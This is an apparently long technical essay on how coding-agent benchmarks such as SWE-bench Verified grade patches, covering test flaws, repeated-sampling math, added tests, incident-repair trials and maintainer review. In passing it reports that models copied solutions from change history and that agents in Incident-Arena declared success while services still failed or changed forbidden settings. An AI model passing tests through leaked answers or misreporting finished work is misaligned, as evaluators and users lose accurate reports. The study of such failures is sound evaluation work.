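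The audit found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the Pylint task with its unmentioned helper function. In 26, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, a SymPy task describes one missing result in a function that finds modular roots, but the developers' change fixed three issues and the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the described issue fails. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

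For its audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so tasks with these tests were more likely to be selected, and the audit was well suited to finding such tests. It was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong patches, because they make a task look easy, and tasks that looked easy were less likely to be selected.

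The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered, or 59.4 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly presents that figure as the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the sample shows how the grading goes wrong but not how often it does so across the benchmark.

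The audit found at least 82 flawed tasks, nearly as many as the 95 or so left unsolved at the best reported score of 80.9 percent. Further gains could therefore come from guessing unstated requirements or from having seen the answers in training. OpenAI found evidence of the latter when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later Django release had introduced it. A model that has already learned the developers' solution can pass the tests even if they are kept out of the agent's working copy.

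OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and its public part has 731 of them. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says that the benchmark uses the same two conditions for a resolved task, and that people expand the task descriptions and check the tests for relevance and unstable results. The best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent within eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter examined the descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

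| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Low-coverage tests as the main problem, share of the 731 tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI summarizes this as about 30 percent of tasks being broken. These percentages refer to the whole public benchmark, unlike the figure for SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers did not closely examine the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true share is higher if the filter missed any flawed tasks.

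Many of the flaws again cause false rejects. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. Low-coverage tests cause false accepts, because an incomplete repair can pass them. The 9.4 percent is the share of tasks where this can happen, and the share of accepted patches that are wrong could be lower or higher.

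Agents can pass broken tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3 percent passes 587 tasks, but the engineers found only 482 that they did not consider broken. At least 105 of its passes must therefore be on broken tasks. Low coverage was the main problem in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of these passes were on tasks with some other main flaw, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description. The model may have inferred the unstated requirement from nearby code or already known the answer. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the solution from the project's change history.

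### Why errors in both directions matter

False rejects and false accepts can cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose an agent submits 100 patches and 60 are correct. If the tests reject 10 correct patches and accept 10 wrong ones, the pass rate is 60 percent, the same as the true repair rate. But someone who merges the 60 accepted patches gets 10 wrong ones, and a developer who studies the 40 failures will look for mistakes in 10 good repairs. The tests may make a different mix of errors on another agent's patches, so the ranking can also be wrong. An evaluator needs both error rates to correct the pass rate.

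Evaluators are more likely to notice false rejects. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which introduced a set of tasks for reviving old software with coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases. The ratio may partly reflect that people investigate surprising failures more often than expected passes.

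If an agent gets several attempts, it can try again after a false reject and may produce a correct patch that passes. But a false accept ends the search with a wrong patch.

### How repeated attempts widen the gap

Suppose an agent samples up to k patches for a defect, one at a time, and submits the first that passes the tests. Each patch is correct with probability p, wrong but passes the tests with probability q, and otherwise fails the tests. For simplicity, assume the tests accept every correct patch.

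All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p − q)^k, so the chance that the agent finds a passing patch is

pass rate = 1 − (1 − p − q)^k.

For the first passing patch to appear on attempt i and be correct, the first i − 1 patches must fail and the next must be correct. The probability of this is (1 − p − q)^(i − 1) × p. Adding up these terms from i = 1 to k gives

correct rate = p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^k].

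The share of submitted patches that are correct is therefore p/(p + q), no matter how many attempts the agent gets. The table uses p = 0.10 and q = 0.05.

| Attempts allowed | Pass | Correct | Pass but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 37% | 19% |
| 10 | 80% | 54% | 27% |
| 20 | 96% | 64% | 32% |
| unlimited | 100% | 67% | 33% |

The tests work equally well on every attempt, and two thirds of the submitted patches are correct however many attempts the agent gets. But with 20 attempts the agent submits a patch for many more defects, so the gap between the pass rate and the repair rate grows from 5 to 32 percentage points. The agent still repairs many more defects with the extra attempts. If the tests rejected every wrong patch, it would repair even more in 20 attempts, 1 − 0.9^20 or 88 percent of the defects.

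A gap between the pass rate and the share of defects repaired can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent gets one attempt per defect and produces a correct patch in 70 percent of cases and a wrong patch that passes the tests in 5 percent. Its pass rate is 75 percent, compared with the first agent's 96 percent after 20 attempts, but it repairs 70 percent of the defects while the first agent repairs 64 percent.

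On SWE-bench, the agent cannot use the hidden tests to select patches during a run. The derivation applies when someone else does, for example by counting a task as solved if any of 20 runs passes, or by keeping the passing runs as training data. It also applies to an agent that selects patches with visible tests, where "pass" refers to those tests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, contrasts unit tests with more comprehensive methods such as proof checkers. If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, q is zero. An evaluator using tests can lower q by adding cases or having maintainers review the patches.

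If the tests are so strict that they reject some correct patches, p has to stand for the probability that a patch is correct and also passes. This can be close to zero when the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state. If wrong patches can pass at all, almost every patch that eventually passes may then be wrong.

### When tasks differ in difficulty

The formula assumes p and q are the same for every task. In practice, an agent solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing patch is more likely to be wrong.

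Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has a 19 percent chance of producing a correct patch and a 1 percent chance of producing an incorrect patch that passes the hidden tests. On a hard task, those chances are 1 percent and 9 percent. With a single attempt per task, 15 percent of tasks get a passing patch and 10 percent get a correct one, so 67 percent of passing patches are correct. If the agent instead makes up to 20 attempts and submits the first patch that passes, 93 percent of tasks get a passing patch and 51 percent get a correct one, so the share falls to 55 percent. An evaluator who inspected only first-attempt patches would therefore overestimate how many of the later passing patches are correct.

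The difference affects how many attempts are worthwhile. Say that a correct patch is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. If all tasks have the same rates, the expected value after k attempts is

(p − cq) / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^k].

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a correct patch (p = 0.10) and a 5% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes the hidden tests (q = 0.05). Let c be the penalty for a wrong patch relative to the value of a correct one. More attempts always help if c is below 2 and always hurt if it is above 2. With the mixture of easy and hard tasks and c = 1, the value peaks at seven attempts. By then, the agent has found a passing patch for most easy tasks, and each further attempt adds more wrong patches than correct ones.

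In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found such peaks in experiments with HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They generated 200 solutions per task with each model, used the original tests to choose which one to submit, and used the much larger HumanEval+ test suite to check whether it was correct. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and the score was 0 if no solution passed the original tests. The best number of attempts was often below 10. In some cases it was zero, because the penalties for wrong solutions outweighed the points for correct ones.

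Solutions that passed the original tests were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models, which limits how much repeated sampling can help a weak model. Even if it could keep trying until it passed the tests on every problem, its accuracy would be no higher than the share of its passing solutions that are correct. It therefore can't catch up with a stronger model whose first-attempt accuracy is above that share. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason.

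The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so its size depends on the benchmark. A short function is also easier to test than a repair to a large project. But the experiment separates selection from evaluation, as a repair evaluation should. If the original HumanEval tests had also been used for the final grade, every submitted solution that passed them would have counted as correct.

### When attempts or verdicts are not independent

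The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model misreads an issue the same way every time, its patches may all share the same fault. In the extreme case, every attempt at a given task has the same outcome, so 20 attempts give the same 15 percent passing and 10 percent correct as one, and the gap stays at 5 points. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) instead models errors as correlated and estimates the correlations from a pilot run. It accounts for errors that different models share and errors that recur when the same verifier judges repeatedly. An evaluator needs such estimates to predict results for 20 attempts from a few trial runs.

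An agent that sees test results can also adapt its next patch to them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which models used generated tests to revise their patches, while a separate set of tests stayed hidden. The table gives the number of patches before and after revision.

| | Pass visible tests | Also pass hidden tests | Fail hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before | 229 | 179 | 50 |
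| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after | 251 | 187 | 64 |
| GPT-4o, before | 176 | 118 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, after | 198 | 127 | 71 |

After revision with feedback, each model gained 22 patches that passed the visible tests, but only 8 or 9 that also passed the hidden ones. Feedback was therefore useful, but someone who knew only the visible results would have overestimated the improvement. The models are old, and the size of the effect may differ for current agents.

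Finally, the formula assumes that the tests always give the same verdict on the same patch. Suppose a wrong patch has a one-in-ten chance of passing an unstable test on each run. If the grader reruns the test up to ten times and accepts the first pass, the patch passes with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that repeating a check until it passes favors patches that pass by chance. It recommends recording each rerun as a new check on the same version of the patch, so that the record shows how many tries a pass required. The evaluator should also choose the number of reruns and the rule for combining their results before seeing any verdict.

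## Adding checks that hidden tests leave out

An evaluator who suspects that wrong patches are passing the hidden tests can add other checks. The main options, from least to most effort, are to run more tests, search for inputs that make the patch fail, watch the repaired system run, and ask the project's maintainers. All of these catch wrong patches that the hidden tests miss, but they can also reject good ones.

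### Running the tests a project already has

The easiest check to add is running all of a project's existing tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu, who exposed the faulty SymPy patch, ran every test file in each project on 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed at least one test that the gold patch passed. In one Django task, the agent's new function for encoding session data was incompatible with the existing function for decoding it, and a test outside the selected files failed as a result.

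Wang, Pradel and Liu took two precautions against rejecting good patches. They reran the deciding tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude unstable ones, and they ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line. With these precautions, there is little reason not to run the whole suite, except on projects where it takes too long.

### Generating new tests

Existing tests cover only the cases that the developers thought of, but a language model can write more at low cost. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used GPT-4o to do this for SWE-bench in four steps:

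1. The model reads the issue, the original tests and a list of the project's files. It picks the three files where new tests fit best, then narrows the choice to functions or classes, and finally to lines.
2. It writes the tests and any imports they need. Yu, Zhu and colleagues drew 61 samples per task, nearly all with high randomness to get varied tests.
3. The system runs the new tests on the program with the gold patch and on the program with the agent's patch. If the results differ, it flags the case.
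4. Two of the researchers read the flagged tests and patches and decide whether the original tests were too weak.

Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task. In one example, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. The new test removed only an x value, and an agent's patch failed with an error because it dropped missing values from x and y separately, which left lists of different lengths.

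The new tests showed that the original tests were weak for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and they overturned 92 (15.7 percent) of the 584 patches SWE-bench had accepted for those tasks. In SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench that overlaps with Verified, the original tests were weak for 23 of the 300 tasks, and the new tests overturned 170 (28.4 percent) of the 599 accepted patches for those tasks. These percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so the share among all accepted patches is much lower.

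UTBoost's total of 345 overturned patches also includes cases where SWE-bench's parser had extracted results from the test logs incorrectly. For example, the parser could not handle an entry that ran over two lines. Correcting it changed the verdict on 79 patches in Verified and 64 in Lite. An evaluator should check the parser before adding tests, because new tests are no use if their results are parsed incorrectly.

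UTBoost compares the gold patch with agents' patches that passed the original tests, so it can't strengthen a task's tests until at least one agent's patch has passed them.

### Comparing a candidate with the gold patch

PatchDiff, built by Wang, Pradel and Liu, writes tests for one candidate patch at a time. It first traces how the developers' tests reach the changed code and selects up to ten functions that those tests call directly, because developers usually have definite expectations of such functions. GPT-4o-mini then receives the function, the surrounding code and both patches, and has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

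PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 accepted patches (29.6 percent), and 215 of those 260 had passed all of the projects' own tests. PatchDiff found no difference for 23 patches that failed the projects' own tests, so neither check replaces the other. Generating tests that target the difference between two patches seems to matter. On 133 of the patches, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two general test generators found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests for these projects.

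Suppose the day counter's gold patch implements the full leap-year rule. The table shows how many days that patch and four candidates count from 28 February to 1 March. All four candidates pass hidden tests for 2023 and 2024.

| Patch | 2000 | 1900 | 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold patch | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Special case for 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leap day every fourth year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leap day every fourth year except century years | 1 | 1 | 1 |
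| Full rule, with the Julian calendar before 1583 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The special-case patch and the patch that excludes all century years both fail a check for the year 2000. The patch that adds a leap day every fourth year passes that check but fails one for 1900. The right answer for both years is clear from the Gregorian calendar. The every-fourth-year patch also differs from the gold patch for 1500, but either answer is acceptable for that year under the outcome definition.

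Most of the differences that Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected were unsettled in this way, so they were uncertain about 51 of their 77 patches. One of the 51 fixed a crash that occurred when saving a Matplotlib figure by not saving the figure's link to its display window. The link stayed empty after reloading, while the gold patch kept it available. The only change requested in the issue was to stop the crash, and the project did not specify whether the link had to be available after reloading. In 2 of the 4 cases that they judged correct, the difference came from changes in the gold patch that were unrelated to the issue. In the other 2, the generated test used an input for which the program has no defined behavior.

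The undecided cases also affect the estimate for the whole set. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated that about 11 percent of all 877 accepted patches were wrong. They applied the share of definite errors in their sample to the 260 flagged patches and added the 23 that only the projects' own tests had caught. If the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31 percent. Both calculations count a patch as correct if neither check flagged it.

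### When added tests reject good patches

A generated test can be too strict because the model that wrote it saw the gold patch and copied one of its incidental choices. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this while making the tests for SWE-bench Verified much stronger. Their system first writes tests for untested code near the change. A language model then produces variants of the gold patch. The system adds tests to catch faulty variants that pass, and loosens tests that reject variants equivalent to the gold patch.

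The result was stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. Yu, Cao and colleagues say UTBoost did this for only 10, although the UTBoost paper reports 26. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In one task, the program had to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion had passed.

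Even with the loosening step, some of the tests were too strict. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation, found new tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of them, and revised or removed those tests. Without this inspection, some of the drop in scores would have come from rejecting correct patches.

The drop in the pass rate alone can't show how accurate the new tests are, because requiring the same patches to pass extra tests can't raise the rate, even if the tests are poor. The evaluator therefore has to read a sample of the newly rejected patches. *Probe to Generate* (2026) reports such an inspection for another method of adding tests, in which all 66 sampled patches were invalid. This is encouraging, but if 4 percent of the newly rejected patches were valid, a sample of 66 would still contain none of them about 7 percent of the time.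 In 36 of the 66 cases, the new test caught the patch because it used a more revealing input, and in another 27 because it checked a whole operation from start to finish.

An older study that Wu and colleagues describe shows that human labels can be wrong too. Generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labeled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of these patches were wrong and that the tests had flagged the other six by mistake.

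Current models are not reliable enough to write such tests unsupervised. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) evaluates a generated test suite on a pool of correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. The best configuration wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the gold patch for 59 percent of tasks, but its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9 percent. The benchmark leaves out issues that models find easy to reproduce, which lowers both figures. It also uses the original benchmarks' tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, so a generated test that is right where those tests are wrong counts as a failure.

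Added tests are a good choice if there is a gold patch and the relevant behavior shows up when a test calls the code. A difference from the gold patch's behavior should count against a patch only after someone has traced the expected result to the issue, a specification or existing behavior.

### Searching for inputs that defeat the patch

A report of a security flaw often comes with an input that triggers it. Many repair systems use this input to build a patch and then replay it to check the patch. Passing this check shows that the input no longer triggers the flaw, which is what the agent was trying to achieve. The cause of the flaw may remain, and other inputs may still reach it.

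A search for counterexamples runs the patched program on new inputs to find one that still causes the failure. Knowing what the patch does helps guide the search. Suppose an evaluator takes the patch that excludes all century years from the leap years and tests it on randomly chosen years from 1583 to 2400. The patch is wrong in only 3 of those 818 years, so 100 random tries have about a 31 percent chance of exposing it. Someone who reads the patch and notices the exception for century years would try 2000 almost immediately.

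*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) applies this idea to 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent first demonstrates the reported vulnerability, and another repairs it. The first agent then looks for a different way to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. If it finds one, the system adds it to a permanent list of cases that the final patch must block, and the repair continues for up to four rounds.

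A separate program determines whether each agent has succeeded. It runs each demonstration and records whether the vulnerability occurred, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive, for example because the build failed. Inconclusive runs earn no credit, since otherwise an agent could appear to have fixed a vulnerability by breaking the test environment. Of the two agents, only the one that repairs can change the program being repaired, and it can't change the demonstrations.

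In 41 of the 101 runs, the search found a counterexample to a patch that had already blocked the original demonstration. It found 68 counterexamples in total, and its success rate did not fall in later rounds, although few runs got that far. With three other models, it found a counterexample in 31 to 47 percent of runs. Some counterexamples may be close variants of earlier ones, because the system rejects only exact repeats.

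Iranmanesh and colleagues evaluated the final patches with handwritten tests that neither agent had seen. These tests covered cases that the project's official fix blocks and cases that it leaves open. They compared the results with those of the same coding agent making one repair from the same report, without a demonstration or a search.

| Average share of held-out cases blocked | Single repair | With repeated search |
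|---|---|---|
| Cases that the official fix blocks (101 vulnerabilities) | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Cases that the official fix leaves open (40 vulnerabilities) | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the repeated search. Giving the repair agent a working demonstration without the search raised the averages by 2.7 and 5.0 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The search added another 3.8 and 15.4 points. On the cases that the official fix blocks, 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities had the same result with both methods, 17 improved and 3 got worse. The full procedure cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a single repair.

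The cases that official fixes leave open also show a weakness of comparing patches with the gold patch. Projects later fixed 14 of these cases, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix. If an agent's patch had handled one of these cases from the start, it would have differed from the gold patch because it was better.

An evaluator can run the search without sending the counterexamples back to the agent, so the result measures the patch the agent submitted. If the agent receives the counterexamples, the evaluator needs new cases for the final grade, which P2Patch had.

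A search for failures can reject a correct patch if it finds one caused by an unrelated defect. Wu and colleagues describe a method that looks for crashes and memory errors without consulting a gold patch. It rejected 321 of 427 incorrect patches, but it also found a crash in a correctly patched program that was caused by an older, unrelated defect. Running the failing input on the original program and on the program with the gold patch can help identify such cases, although a failure with the gold patch may also mean that the official fix is incomplete.

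Two repair agents' patches can differ in quality even when tests find no difference between them. Wang, Basque and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the repair agents Kumushi and Codex with crash replay, the developers' tests or fuzzing. Reviewers who didn't know which agent had written which patch then compared the patches for 144 flaws. They preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the two equally good in the other 37. A difference this large would be unlikely if the patches were of equal quality (p = 0.0065).

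Counterexample search works best when a program can detect the failure without knowing the correct output, as it can with many crashes and security flaws. To detect a wrong number, such as the day counter's result, the evaluator also needs an independent source for the right answer.

### Watching the repaired system run

Some repairs look complete until a service restarts or customers return. A configuration change may exist only in memory, or clearing a queue may stop an alarm while the underlying cause refills the queue. To detect these failures, the evaluator has to keep the system running after the agent finishes.

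Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, built 20 such tasks on three applications: a workplace chat service, business management software and an online shop. Each run starts a fresh copy of the application with simulated traffic and a planted fault. The agent has one hour to repair it and gets only the access that the task allows. It then has to pass two gates, neither of which uses a language model as a judge:

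- The **outcome gate** sends fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent has stopped. It measures how many requests succeed, how long they take and how often errors occur, and compares these values with limits based on the healthy system.
- The **safety gate** restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact.

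Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials across ten models and several levels of reasoning effort. The best configuration passed 64.3 percent of its trials. The table shows how often the two gates agreed.

| | Safety gate passed | Safety gate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gate passed | 1,139 | 990 |
| Outcome gate failed | 246 | 625 |

The overall pass rate was 38 percent with both gates, but would have been 71 percent with the outcome gate alone. In one task, all 150 trials passed the outcome gate, which checks whether the service recovered, but only 15 also passed the safety gate.

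Fu and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. A failure can belong to several of these classes.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The planted fault or the damage it had caused was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 |
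| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

The classification covers 1,948 failures, 87 more than the gate results imply, so the counts are approximate. They still show that "failed" covers different outcomes. A repair that disappears after a restart has not fixed the defect, whereas an agent that repairs the fault but also changes a forbidden setting may have fixed it, and the problem is possible damage or a breach of its instructions. The safety gate combines both kinds of failure in one verdict, so an evaluator who wants to count repairs should record the restart test and the permission check separately.

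Applying the reference repair did not guarantee a pass. In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of these (59 percent) passed both gates. Another 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, the repair had not yet taken full effect; for example, a backlog was still shrinking. More often, the agent had stopped without cleaning up duplicated records or other damage from the fault, which kept the service outside its limits. Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change that undid the repair or exceeded a permitted limit.

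Repairs that differ from the reference can also pass the gates. Of the 1,329 trials in which the agent did not complete the reference repair, 73 passed. But an alternative repair that needs a setting outside the permitted list fails even if it works and causes no damage. A sound repair that needs ten minutes to clear a backlog can also fail because the window is three minutes. The evaluator should set the window and the permitted changes according to what an operator of the system would accept.

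Fu and colleagues tested the outcome gate separately with a fault that came back about once a second, so that no repair could last. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the problem, each time after a test succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. The outcome gate marked all 11 as failures. In each, the agent had reported what it saw but hadn't watched for long enough.

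This kind of check is worth the effort for running services, where a fault can depend on traffic, stored data or timing. Someone has to build the environment, measure its healthy state and run a separate copy for each trial. This work limits how many different faults a benchmark can include, and 13 of Incident-Arena's 20 tasks use the chat service. The best model's average pass rate over all reasoning levels was 59 percent, with a wide uncertainty interval of 43 to 74 percent. For an ordinary code repair such as the day counter, a clean build followed by the same tests is usually enough to see whether the patch lasts.

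### Asking the maintainers

A patch can pass every automated check and still be one the project would reject. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers (two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, ranging in age from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

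The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason if they rejected it, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable. METR told them not to penalize missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any.

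METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged every one of them years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68 percent. This baseline shows how strict or inconsistent the reviews were. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the rate at which patches passed SWE-bench's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the agents' patches passed the tests and about 23 percent were acceptable to the maintainers, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

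The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It also relies on only 47 human patches, so the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap of 24.2 points could therefore be as small as roughly 16 points or as large as 30. METR's own error estimates do not include this uncertainty.

The gap is not the share of unfixed defects, because maintainers reject patches for several reasons. METR distinguished three main ones:

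- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or the solution itself has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, for example, or does not follow the project's standards.

Only a rejection for failing at core functionality is direct evidence that the patch did not fix the defect. A patch that damages other code also misses the target outcome. Poor code quality makes a patch harder to maintain, but the patch may still fix the defect.

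In a hypothetical review of 100 patches that passed the tests, maintainers accept 50, reject 15 because the issue remains, 10 because other code breaks, and 25 for code quality. The acceptance rate is 50 percent, but 75 patches fixed the defect without known damage. Reporting the acceptance rate as the repair rate would therefore understate the agent's ability to fix defects by 25 percentage points. The 75 may be slightly too high, because a maintainer who rejects a patch for code quality may not look for a subtle bug.

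In METR's study, the reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches functionally wrong. The acceptance rate hardly changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. This progress in repair would not be visible from the acceptance rate alone.

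Maintainers can also detect good patches that the tests reject. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's audits might suggest, but OpenAI looked for faulty tests in tasks it had reason to suspect.

METR did not test what agents could achieve with feedback. Each agent had one attempt, whereas developers usually revise their patches after review. The maintainers also reviewed patches without the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. The study covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and newer models might do better. METR found weak evidence that acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but this trend largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

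Maintainer review is the best check when the evaluator wants to know whether a project would use the patches, or when only the maintainers know the requirements. It takes too much work to repeat after every change to an agent, so most evaluators will have to limit it to a sample of patches. The review form should have separate questions on whether the patch fixes the issue, whether it breaks anything and whether the maintainer would merge it. The first two answers count towards the repair rate, and the third measures how ready the patch is for use.

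## Combining process and outcome in one score

Even with good outcome checks, an evaluator may want to give credit for how the agent worked. A regression test is useful to a project, and a correct diagnosis can save an engineer time when the repair fails. The evaluator can combine process and outcome scores in a weighted sum, count process points only if the defect was fixed, or report the two scores separately.

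### A weighted sum, a gate or two numbers

Suppose a score for the leap-day defect gives 20 points for reproducing the failure, 20 for stating where the cause is, 20 for a regression test, 10 for an explanation and 30 for the repair. The table shows how four runs would score.

| What the agent did | Weighted sum | Repair as gate | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the repair | 70 | 0 | not repaired, process 70 of 70 |
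| Reproduced and located the failure, then stopped | 40 | 0 | not repaired, process 40 of 70 |
| Repaired the function, submitted no other evidence | 30 | 30 | repaired, process 0 of 70 |
| Everything | 100 | 100 | repaired, process 70 of 70 |

In the weighted sum, process points can make up for unrepaired defects. If R is the percentage of defects an agent repairs and P is the average percentage of process points it earns, its average score is 0.3R + 0.7P. Ten more points of P therefore offset a loss of 23 points of R. An agent that repairs 60 percent of defects and earns 40 percent of the process points scores 46, while one that repairs 40 percent and earns 60 percent of the process points scores 54.

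If the repair carries more than half the weight, a run that repairs a given defect always scores higher than one that doesn't. But an agent that repairs fewer defects can still have a higher average score. If the repair is worth 60 points and process is worth 40, an agent that repairs nothing can average 40, while an agent that repairs half the defects but earns no process points averages 30.

A gate lowers the highest score without a repair from 70 to 0, but the weights still affect how agents rank. With the original weights of 30 points for the repair and 70 for process, an agent that repairs 60 percent of defects and submits no other evidence averages 18, while one that repairs 20 percent with full evidence each time averages 20. If the repair is worth 80 points and process 20, the same agents average 48 and 20.

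The gate also removes partial credit. An agent that found the month table and one that never opened the right file both score 0. This matters little to someone buying a repair agent, but a developer loses information about what to improve.

The loss can matter even more in training. Many methods run an agent several times on the same defect and reinforce what it did in the runs with above-average scores. If the agent repairs a hard defect in 5 percent of runs, the probability that a group of eight runs all fail is 0.95^8, or 66 percent. With a gate, all eight then score 0, so none is above average and the group contributes nothing to training. A weighted sum still separates the runs, but only by their process points, so the agent may learn to write better explanations instead of better patches. Running 32 attempts lowers the probability of an all-zero group to 19 percent but takes four times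 as much compute, and starting with easier defects takes less.

Errors in the outcome check also affect the score more with a gate than with a weighted sum. If hidden tests reject one in ten correct patches, an agent that does everything right loses 3 points on average with the weighted sum and 10 with the gate. A wrong patch that passes the tests gets 30 undeserved points with the sum and up to 100 with the gate.

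Reporting process and repair as separate numbers avoids having to decide how much weight to give each. An evaluator who needs a ranking can order agents by repair rate and compare their process only where the repair rates are too close to tell apart. But most training methods need a single number, so a developer who trains on the results still has to choose a formula. A gate with most of the points on the repair is the safer choice, provided the agent repairs enough defects to learn from.

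### The case for scoring the process

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, measured how differently agents can work and still pass. They collected 2,614 runs of the coding agent OpenHands with eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs, they scored each run in four steps:

1. Fixed rules label every action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, which means planning and bookkeeping.
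2. The system merges five passing runs of the same task into a graph of routes that led to a pass. It leaves out the run it is about to score.
3. It measures how much of the reference the run covers and whether the run moves forward through the stages. Going back a stage or blindly repeating an action lowers the score.
4. It combines these measures into a quality score from 0 to 100, in which passing the tests is worth 10 points.

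Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a quality score below 47 a Lucky Pass. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7 percent) were Lucky Passes. The table gives the results by model, with ranks in parentheses.

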